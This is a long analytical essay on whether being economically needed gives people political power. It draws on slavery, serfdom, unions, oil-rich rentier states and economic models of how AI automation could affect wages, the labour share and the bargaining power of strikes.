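Slavery shows that being needed does not by itself bring rights. In 1860 the cotton economy of the American South depended on the forced labour of nearly four million people. That dependence gave owners a reason to hunt down people who escaped and to stop those who remained from meeting or learning to read. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands fled to the Union army, depriving the South of their work, in what the historian W. E. B. Du Bois later described as a general strike. Their labour had been valuable for generations, but they could withdraw it on that scale only when an army was nearby to protect them.

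Labour shortages after the Black Death were followed by more freedom for peasants in some parts of Europe and less in others. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, which made workers scarcer and more valuable. In England, Parliament tried to hold down wages by law, but landlords competed for tenants, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, lords responded to scarce labour over the following centuries by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Russia's law code of 1649 let landowners reclaim runaway serfs no matter how long ago they had left.

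Scarce labour gives workers better offers elsewhere, but it also gives employers more reason to stop them from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful and workers are few, landowners can profit from labour only if the state helps them hold workers by force. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Villages in western Europe often had long experience of managing common land and resisting their lords together, while many in eastern Europe had weaker institutions of their own. The comparison shows that scarce labour alone did not make workers free, but it does not isolate the effect of organisation, since other historians put more weight on towns, grain exports or the strength of the state.

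South Africa under apartheid shows that needing workers can lead a government to repress them as well as to grant them rights. The white minority relied on black workers throughout apartheid and controlled them by force. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's book, the economy depended more on these workers as it developed, and they became better organised. The government first responded with bans, imprisonment, torture and murder. It legalised African trade unions in the 1970s, but majority rule came only in 1994, after sanctions and the disruption caused by repression had made apartheid less profitable.

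### Schools and votes with other origins

Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as a response to the state's need for its citizens, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars because they hoped to teach obedience. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for instance, the government expanded schooling more in the provinces that had rebelled.

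These governments did depend on their people not to rebel, but that dependence led them to shape what people wanted as well as to serve it. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Paglayan's earlier study of 109 countries, found that in about three-quarters of those that became democratic, most children could already attend primary school before democracy arrived. This weakens the link that Acemoglu and Robinson draw between the vote and mass education, although Britain may be an exception.

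In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, the causes of democracy are hard to separate. Kulveit and colleagues credit the move to democracy partly to autocrats who had invested in education. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise land reform. South Korea redistributed half its farmland, and Taiwan about a quarter, when communism threatened both governments around 1949. They suggest that the resulting equality reduced unrest, which allowed the governments to delay democracy for decades.

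India is a difficult case for any theory that links the vote to industrial workers. Its 1950 constitution gave every adult a vote when most people farmed and fewer than one in five could read. The members of the assembly that wrote it owed their seats to a much narrower electorate, but the Congress party had promised universal suffrage for about two decades. Beliefs about equality clearly mattered. So did a mass movement whose supporters had refused to pay taxes, boycotted British goods and gone on strike, though they mainly put pressure on the colonial government.

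Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that women's suffrage does not fit the revolutionary theory well either. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they did not pose a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's votes mostly to changing social values, and note elsewhere that those values shifted as women entered the workforce. Women's usefulness as workers may therefore have helped them win the vote indirectly, by changing what people thought was fair.

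### Unions and democratic decline

If being needed helps people defend the democratic rights they already have, countries with strong unions should find it easier to resist leaders who undermine elections, courts and the press. In *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"*, Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) tested whether unions make voters less likely to support antidemocratic parties, and whether unions lead the opposition once an elected government starts to dismantle democracy.

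For the first test, they compared the most recent parliamentary elections in 34 European countries. They found essentially no correlation between union density (the share of workers who belong to a union) and the vote for anti-establishment parties. Nor did they find one for the share of workers covered by union contracts. "Anti-establishment" is a broader category than "antidemocratic", but other ways of classifying the parties led to the same conclusion.

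Surveys of individual voters gave similar results. Among Americans without a college degree who voted for a major party in 2024, 55% of union members and 54% of non-members chose Donald Trump, whom Ahlquist and Ntounias class as explicitly antidemocratic. In Germany's 2025 election, blue-collar union members were more likely than other blue-collar workers to vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany.

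The second test covered 11 episodes of democratic decline since 2000, in Greece, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, Poland, the United States, Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, India and Turkey. Ahlquist and Ntounias used ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks experts which groups keep a government in power and which are trying to remove it. There was no episode in which most experts named unions as important opponents. In Poland and Mexico, most named them as supporters of the government.

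The ratings are a rough measure. Experts could choose only a category that combined urban workers and unions, and the question about opponents covered efforts to remove the government, so a union that had blocked a single harmful law might not count. The study also cannot show what would have happened without unions, and Ahlquist and Ntounias accept that things could have been worse.

They attribute the results to the decline of the unions. Membership has fallen across rich countries, strikes have become rare, and many unions now rely on legal privileges such as automatic collection of dues. A hostile government can remove those privileges, which gives union leaders a reason to cooperate with it. Public employees' unions are especially vulnerable because the government is also their members' employer.

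South Korea is the main exception. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, a large union federation joined parties and civic groups within hours to organise a general strike, and Yoon's attempt failed. The federation had members in key industries and a tradition of independence from the state. Martial law was also sudden and obvious, whereas most elected leaders who weaken democracy do so in small steps that give people no clear moment to strike.

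In 1920 German unions helped to defeat a coup against the Weimar Republic by calling a general strike. In 1933, with millions of Germans out of work, the main union federation declared itself neutral and took part in a Nazi parade. The next day stormtroopers seized its offices and arrested its leaders.

### When being needed helps

The historical record supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues make. Being needed helps people when they can withhold their work together, and when employers or rulers would lose more by forcing them back than by giving way. Coal miners and the South Korean strikers were often in this position, but most serfs in eastern Europe and enslaved people in the American South were not, however valuable their labour was.

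Many workers today are needed but poorly organised, so automation would take less influence from them than the argument about AI suggests. Workers who can still strike effectively, however, could lose a source of power that earlier generations used to win rights for many others. People without jobs could still threaten revolt, but they couldn't add the pressure of a strike. No government in history could manage with almost nobody working, though states that depend on oil revenue come closest.

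Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote suggests that people seek lasting rights because they expect their present power to fade. If workers expect AI to reduce their power, they have reason to press for legal and political protections while employers and governments still need workers.

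## Do states with oil income neglect their citizens?

A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without collecting much tax, and it needs few people to produce the oil. Political scientists call a country that relies mainly on such income a rentier state. Rent here means what the owner of something scarce earns beyond the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60.

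Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours, according to Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). If governments serve people mainly because they need them, these governments should serve their citizens unusually badly, perhaps by giving them less say in politics or spending less on their health and schooling. The evidence is much more consistent about politics than about spending.

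### How oil money could weaken citizens

According to rentier-state theory, a government that depends on taxes has to persuade or force many people to hand over part of their income. Those people can hide their earnings, protest, or demand a say in return. Tilly argued that this kind of bargaining led to limits on the power of European kings. A government with enough oil money does not need to tax people's earnings, so they have less to bargain with and less reason to ask where public money goes.

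Some case studies fit this account. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the old merchant families once they had oil. Jordan relied on foreign aid and money sent home by its workers abroad, and when both fell in the 1980s, people pressed harder for representation. But Ross also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers spent the money. Heavy taxes there caused rural revolts, but these did not lead to pressure for democracy.

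An experiment in Indonesia's Blora district supports the tax argument more directly. The political scientist Laura Paler found that a treatment built around taxation led people to monitor their officials more, while one built around a windfall did not, according to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013), a review of research on how natural resources can harm the countries that have them.

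Rulers can also use oil money to buy loyalty. They can hand out government jobs, contracts and cheap fuel, so people who might otherwise have joined an opposition have something to lose. Business associations and other groups that depend on government money are unlikely to challenge the government, so people who want change have fewer organisations to work through.

Some people will demand change anyway, and oil money can pay to repress them. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. A ruler can combine these methods by offering most people low taxes and generous jobs and imprisoning those who still demand change.

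### The intelligence curse

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that AI able to do almost any job would be more like oil than like the steam engine or the computer, because it takes enormous capital to build, a few companies and states will probably control it, and they can earn money from it without employing or taxing many people. They also argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. In their view, AI would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

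Schools, for example, are a good investment for a government that taxes wages, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, but that return disappears if AI does the work. Drago and Laine agree with the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but argue that the government will have no incentive to fund the schools. By their own account, though, governments also look after people who can remove them from office, and parents would still have votes.

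Drago and Laine also propose a warning sign. The curse will be taking hold, they write, when other governments' revenue looks like that of states that rely on oil or mining. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the share alone cannot distinguish a state that looks after its people from one that neglects them. Norway and Congo have nearly the same share, yet Norway is among the best places in the world to live, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

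Drago and Laine make a parallel claim about firms. Technology companies in Silicon Valley pay high salaries and even do their employees' laundry because they compete for scarce staff. AI would end that competition from the bottom of the company upwards, which Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement. In their example, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most firms dismiss nobody but hire fewer graduates, so the bottom layer shrinks as existing juniors are promoted or leave. Later, managers use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs. Better systems then replace middle managers and senior staff, and in a few firms the board finally replaces the chief executive.

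Drago and Laine call the last step their most speculative. They expect regulation, unions, sceptical managers and the value some industries place on prestige and personal relationships to slow the process. AI would also have to improve on schedule. A firm that stops hiring graduates will run short of experienced managers some years later. If AI cannot do the managers' work by then, those who remain will be able to demand more than they do now.

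If AI can do their work, even people with rare talents, whom rich investors now struggle to find and hire, would lose bargaining power. In Drago and Laine's best case, society would resemble Norway but be richer, more unequal and more static. Everyone would live well, but people without capital would have almost no chance of changing the wider world. That would be relative disempowerment. Their worse cases include wages too low to live on.

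### Comfortable and neglected citizens

Oil states already vary widely in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and both were still ruled by autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

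Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how serious a threat of revolt each ruler faced. They expect most oil-rich rulers to enrich a small group unless that threat is serious, because welfare brings such rulers little economic return. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during a rebellion in the south of the country and had good reason to seek popular support. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which people win concessions because they pose a threat to rulers, even if nobody needs their labour.

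Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, they argue that a frightened ruler's concessions may not last, and they add that automated surveillance and armed drones could prevent pressure from building up again. Qaboos had neither, so Oman's experience offers little reassurance on this point.

The Gulf monarchies do not fit well with theories that states treat people well because they are useful. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they have few political rights and can lose their right to stay if they lose their jobs. Citizens, whose labour matters much less to the economy, receive secure government jobs, free health care and subsidies. Rulers evidently have reasons besides labour to look after their citizens, including a wish to keep their loyalty. But these citizens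 have little power to replace their rulers, much like the comfortable but powerless people in Drago and Laine's best case.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross tested the political half of the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether countries whose economies relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later. He adjusted for each country's income, earlier democracy score, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

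The harm was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field that exported $10 billion a year would cause a loss of 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people and bring governments less money, had no such effect.

Ross then tested possible reasons for the effect. When he accounted for taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Accounting for government spending instead reduced it by 7%, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6%. Low taxes therefore seem to explain part of the effect, but most of it remained unexplained. Higher taxes were followed by more democracy, but this link faded after two or three years.

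A comparison between countries can mislead if oil states already differed from other states before they had oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used that comparison as their main method. They assembled histories that in some cases ran from 1800 to 2006, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries whose records they plotted, only 8 showed the pattern of a resource curse, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

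Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that the effect of oil appeared only around 1980. Before the 1970s a handful of foreign companies controlled most oil production in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

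Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, non-producers moved to democracy five times as often.

They also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more, so the improvement isn't evidence against a curse.

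Andersen and Ross are persuasive about the timing. Only four countries produced a significant amount of oil per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006, so most of the two centuries of data contain little evidence about oil's effects. Their explanation is less certain because oil prices soared in the same decade as the nationalisations, so governments gained more money as well as more control over it. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the change. They also estimate a modest effect, with oil explaining about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984.

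Most other research has reached similar conclusions. Ross's review describes a meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy. Pooling studies cannot correct an error they share, but the effect evidently doesn't depend on one team's data. According to the review, no country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960.

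The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. The political scientist Thad Dunning suggests that where wealth is very unequal, oil money makes the rich less afraid of democracy, because a democratic government can pay for welfare without seizing their property. If taxes on AI companies could fund welfare similarly, wealthy people might have less reason to resist democracy. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (2010) called it an exaggeration to say that oil condemned Russia to authoritarian rule. Russia has become far more authoritarian since then, though oil is only one possible cause.

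A low democracy score does not show whether oil kept a dictatorship in power or destroyed a democracy. The difference matters for AI because the argument for gradual disempowerment is largely about people who already have a vote. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) tested these effects separately, using data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They found that greater dependence on resource income made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived. For example, suppose a dictatorship as dependent on oil as Saudi Arabia would otherwise have a 5% chance of being a democracy in ten years. A permanent rise in resource income from 35% to 38.5% of its economy would reduce that chance to about 2.3%.

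That is good news for citizens of democracies, but it comes from countries that depended much less on oil than Saudi Arabia does. All the countries where resources averaged at least a quarter of the economy were dictatorships, so Wiens and colleagues had almost no evidence on how a democracy would fare if its government could fund itself mainly from something other than its people's work.

Some researchers have found that oil makes democracies more stable, others that it endangers the poorer ones. Studies of local government in the United States, Brazil and Argentina suggest that windfalls help elected officials stay in office. In Brazil, a 10% increase in money from the federal government also raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points. People in these places kept their right to vote, but it seems to have become a weaker check on the officials they elected.

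### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and remained one. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press, when it discovered its first big oil field in 1969. The government put much of the oil income into a fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote about it. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, who warns that other countries may find this hard to copy because Norway's institutions already worked so well.

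Whether a country was democratic before it found oil seems to matter elsewhere too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela had been exporting oil for decades before its lasting democracy began in 1958. It survived about forty years, until elected leaders dismantled it.

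Like Norway when it found oil, today's rich democracies would already have established institutions when a windfall from AI arrived. But Norway has continued to depend on its citizens' work and taxes. By Ross's measure of exports, oil made up about 13% of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Roughly 70% of Norwegian government revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and spending, and a strike by Norwegian nurses or teachers is as disruptive as one anywhere else. Norway shows that strong institutions can manage a great deal of unearned money while citizens keep their economic influence, but it is much weaker evidence about a country whose citizens have lost that influence.

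### Where AI differs from oil

Governments own most of the world's oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. Private ownership should make it harder for a ruler to spend AI income as their own. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of an oil curse in the years when foreign companies took most of the profit. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal concluded from a study of five former Soviet oil and gas producers that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

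But those governments could also tax people who worked. If AI left most citizens with little income, the government would depend on AI companies for tax revenue instead, and citizens might be no better off than in an oil state.

An oil field can't be moved abroad, but an AI company can move its headquarters, its profits and some of its computing. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers have the most reason to make binding promises to people who can take their wealth elsewhere. If three AI companies each paid 20% of a country's taxes, a threat by one of them to leave could influence the government more than a petition from a million people who paid almost no tax. The government would still have some leverage over the companies, because data centres and power stations are harder to move.

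Being able to move their wealth abroad might also make the owners of AI less hostile to democracy. The political scientist Carles Boix has argued that elites resist democracy more fiercely when their wealth cannot leave the country, because voters could seize it. Owners who can move their money have less to fear from elections because voters could take less from them.

The analogy also depends on AI earning large rents. Oil earns them because oil that is cheap to extract is scarce and exporters limit the supply. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push its price down towards its cost. Much of the benefit would then go to the people and firms that used it, and no small group would have an oil-like income from AI itself. Lower prices would not restore citizens' jobs, though, and owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land or electricity, could collect the rents instead.

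Oil eventually runs out, and its price can collapse long before that, so governments that depend on it have a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia has tried to build up private business under its Vision 2030 plan, and has loosened some restrictions on women over the same period. Citizens of an oil state could do plenty of taxable work if their government educated them for it. Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove this reason to invest in people, because it does not run out and would also do the work in other industries better than people could. On this point, the comparison with oil probably understates the danger.

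Even the richest oil states need engineers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. In late 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's oil exports and helped to bring down the Shah, even though he had spent much of the oil money on his army. A government that had automated its oil fields, army and offices would not have to fear such a strike. It would still depend on whoever or whatever could shut those systems down. If people could do so, a few of them would have the power that Iran's oil workers had, while everyone else would have less power than the citizens of oil states have now.

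## When would human work lose its bargaining power?

Pay, the labour share of national income and the power to strike can move in opposite directions, though arguments about AI often treat them as one thing. For example, nobody could have judged how much power Iran's oil workers had in 1978 from their wages or from the labour share of the country's income.

A worker's wage depends largely on what her employer would lose if she alone left, but a strike can cost the employer far more because many people leave together. The economist David Autor pointed out that a construction site without construction workers "produces nothing", however many cranes it has. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* objected that this doesn't show that cranes raise builders' pay, which depends on what one more builder would add. That is a fair point about wages, but Autor's remark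 does describe what happens when all the builders strike.

### Pay, the labour share and the cost of stopping

Economists often describe how machines and people combine with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights it is:

*Y* = *A*(0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (including the computers that run AI), *L* is labour, and *A* is overall productivity, which equals 1 in this example. The two 0.5s are the weights. The exponent ρ determines how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by 2%.

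With one unit of capital and one of labour, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labour share is 50%. If competition makes employers pay workers what an extra unit of labour adds, the labour share is *L*^ρ/(*K*^ρ + *L*^ρ). Raising capital to 100 while keeping labour at 1 then gives the following results.

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
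| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 30.3 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines are of little use without people, so people become the scarce input and almost all the income goes to them. When it is 2, labour's share of income falls to about 9%, but the wage still rises 5.5-fold because output has grown thirtyfold. With perfect substitutes, the wage stays flat because an extra worker adds exactly as much output as before.

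In the middle row, workers lose bargaining power even though their earnings rise to 5.5 times the starting level. A general strike would have cut economic output by 75% at the start, but would now cut it by 17%. A survey of living standards would miss this change, because it would show workers thriving.

Most published estimates of the elasticity range from 0.5 to 1.5, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). These estimates are based on earlier kinds of machines, and a single number cannot describe a technology that helps workers for years and then replaces them.

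### When machines can do the last tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled that change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks that need different amounts of computing, and assume that machines can do the ones that need less computing first. Output requires all the tasks, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

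A simple example of the model has ten equally important tasks, ten workers, and ninety machines that can each do as much as one worker. If machines can do eight of the tasks, there are about eleven machines for each of those and five workers for each of the other two. Labour is scarcer than capital, so a worker earns more than a machine. If machines can do nine tasks, there are ten machines on each and ten workers on the last one, so workers no longer earn more. If machines can also do part of the last task, some workers have to move to tasks that machines also do, and every worker earns only what a machine earns.

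Wages can collapse while some work still requires people. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

More capital can delay the fall or reverse it. Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, roughly as in the past century. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely.
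- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- AI rapidly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long list that it cannot do. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

The outcome depends mostly on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. If it does, machines eventually reach that limit and wages collapse, however much people save. Otherwise, wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and stop growing when they take over 18%.

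In one extension, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages peak after about ten years even on the slow path. In another, AI also speeds up research, and the better technology raises everyone's productivity, so wages can recover after a collapse.

The model has competitive markets, workers who can switch tasks freely, and a single household that owns all the capital. That household gets richer even as its wages collapse, but a real family whose wages collapsed would get richer only if it owned enough capital.

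Korinek and Suh do not discuss strikes, but their assumptions imply that as long as even one essential task needs people, output would fall to zero if everyone refused to work, even after wages had collapsed. Workers would therefore have great power if they could all act together. That has always been difficult, and each worker would be easy to replace with somebody whom a machine had displaced.

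### What would set the wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Restrepo (2025) looks at what happens after AGI arrives. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any work if given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

Under those assumptions, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same work. If the computing time needed to do a translator's work for a year rents for $30,000, no employer will pay the translator more than that. The wage stays above zero because the translator frees up compute that is useful elsewhere, but it stops rising with the economy, so labour's share of income tends towards zero as compute grows.

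Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit might be 10^54 operations a second. The comparison is crude, because a computer need not imitate a brain to do a person's job, but it suggests why compute could be scarce enough to support wages at first and not later.

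Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always withdraw as a group to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much in total. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall, but they use a different starting point. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that had no compute at all, while Korinek and Suh's wages fall from a peak that workers reached because they had plenty of machines to work with, down to what they would earn with no machines. The fall from that peak is what matters to someone living through the change.

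The withdrawal argument also works only if the zone has land and energy. If AI companies outbid people for them, wages could fall below their old level. Restrepo replies that the total income from wages and land rents would still rise, which helps people who own land.

Machines might approach full automation without ever reaching it. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, found that labour's share of income can then remain stable, because the few tasks left to people become very valuable, but only if automation is slow compared with investment. Their formula gives a limit of 4% of the remaining tasks automated per year if the elasticity is 0.5 and the return on capital exceeds depreciation and savers' impatience by 8 percentage points. Above that limit, labour's share can vanish, though workers' consumption still grows.

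The calibration puts the United States below the limit. It relies on a 2024 estimate of how much work AI would automate in the following decade, so the result may not hold if AI advances faster than the estimate assumes.

### Could a smaller labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik argue that in rich countries, automation that shrinks labour's share of output would probably raise the average wage. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it rises if output per worker grows more than enough to offset the smaller share. For example, if the labour share falls from 60% to 55% while output per worker rises from $100 to $120, the average wage rises from $60 to $66. They show that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

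They then estimated the effect for the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and found that the labour share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. For the United States, they estimated that cutting the share by 1% of its value, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. By their account, the falling share contributed about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

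These figures depend on why the share falls. Autor and Kausik assume that new technology or investment causes the fall. They expect wages to fall if companies are instead using market power to keep more of the income. The estimate may also depend partly on units, because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. The logarithm is about 5.3 for $200 of capital but negative if the same amount is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, and the fitted coefficients may not fully offset the difference.

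Even taken at face value, the result concerns modest changes from today's levels. In the same equations, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, so at some point further falls in the share must lower the wage. The result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while many people lose their jobs. Autor and Kausik warn that income moving from workers to owners could bring the political problems of resource-rich states. Pay in a country could rise as they describe, and the country could still end up in the middle row of the table, where a strike matters much less.

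### What a strike would cost

If a plant produces $1 million of goods a day and nobody can replace its striking workers, each day of a strike costs it $1 million in lost output. If AI can keep 95% of output going, the loss falls to $50,000 a day. The workers' wages may be the same in both cases, but their threat to strike is worth only a twentieth as much in the second.

The plant also stops paying strikers. If its payroll is $200,000 a day, it would save more than the $50,000 it lost, as long as the AI cost less than $150,000 a day to run. An employer in that position has little reason to wait for a strike. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of how digital technology helps employers resist unions, notes that employers who could replace strikers with AI would probably do so well before a walkout.

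AI is more likely to serve as a strikebreaker when it is too expensive for everyday use. If it cost $400,000 a day, the plant would normally keep its workers because they are cheaper. During a strike, after the saving on wages, closing would cost the plant $800,000 a day, while running the AI would cost only $250,000. The loss that workers could threaten to impose would have fallen by more than two-thirds before AI had taken any jobs, so employment figures would not show the change.

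Automation has already limited the effect of strikes on the Paris metro. A strike over pay in February 2022 closed six lines and disrupted most of the others, and only lines 1 and 14, which have no drivers, were unaffected, as Cyprus Mail's *major strike at paris metro disrupts daily commute for millions* (2022) reported. The same two lines had run normally through the long strike of December 2019, though some trains were extremely crowded, according to The Local's *Strikes in France continue on Friday but Paris transport turmoil eases...slightly* (2019). Both strikes still disrupted travel because two lines could not carry the whole city, but each additional driverless line would make the next strike less disruptive.

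Software can weaken a strike without doing the strikers' work. During a strike by graduate workers at Boston University, an email caused a backlash over the idea of replacing them with AI. The university denied planning this, and *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* found no evidence that it had used AI in their place. The study gives a more concrete example, the system that stores course materials, grades and attendance records. Teachers could withhold these when they kept them on paper, but when they are on a server, an administrator can give someone else access in minutes.

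### Workers in the last unautomated tasks

Automation can also make the remaining workers more powerful. If the plant once needed 1,000 people and now needs 20 technicians whom nobody can replace, a full strike still costs it $1 million a day, but that is now $50,000 per striker instead of $1,000. It is also easier to organise 20 people than 1,000. The coal miners and railwaymen in Timothy Mitchell's history had a similar advantage.

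Pay can rise for the same reason. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The result is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. If a machine does one task at the same quality, she can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, and the result is worth about 78. Automating one task has made her more valuable, but if the machine can do all five, her employer no longer needs her.

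Adopting AI is expensive, so firms have more reason to do it when they can automate a whole job, as Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out. People whose jobs consist of only a few tasks are therefore at greater risk than those whose jobs involve many.

But high pay makes a job a better target for automation. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies American jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere because of bargaining, licensing rules or employers' own policies. For example, a welder might earn $27 an hour in such a job but only $20 in another. A machine that does the work for $24 an hour saves the employer $3, even though it costs $4 more than the welder's time is worth elsewhere. Between 1980 and 2016, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. The paper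 estimates that targeting these higher-paying jobs cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation.

That research covers robots and office software, not current AI, and it does not distinguish pay raised by unions from pay that is high for other reasons. Still, it suggests that when a union wins a large raise, the employer has a stronger reason to automate the work.

How long the advantage lasts depends on what is holding automation back. If the obstacle is a shortage of compute, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually to other tasks as computing gets cheaper. If nobody yet knows how to build the software, pay for the last tasks left to people can stay high until someone works it out, and then drop at once. Those workers might have years of unusual influence and little warning before it ends.

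They would also be a shrinking group. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, an ever smaller fraction of workers can earn ever more while everyone else's wage falls to what a machine earns. The 20 technicians could use their strike to protect the 980 people who have left, but they would be under no economic pressure to do so.

### Why work might keep some value

People often answer these worries with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. In the same way, people might keep the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest.

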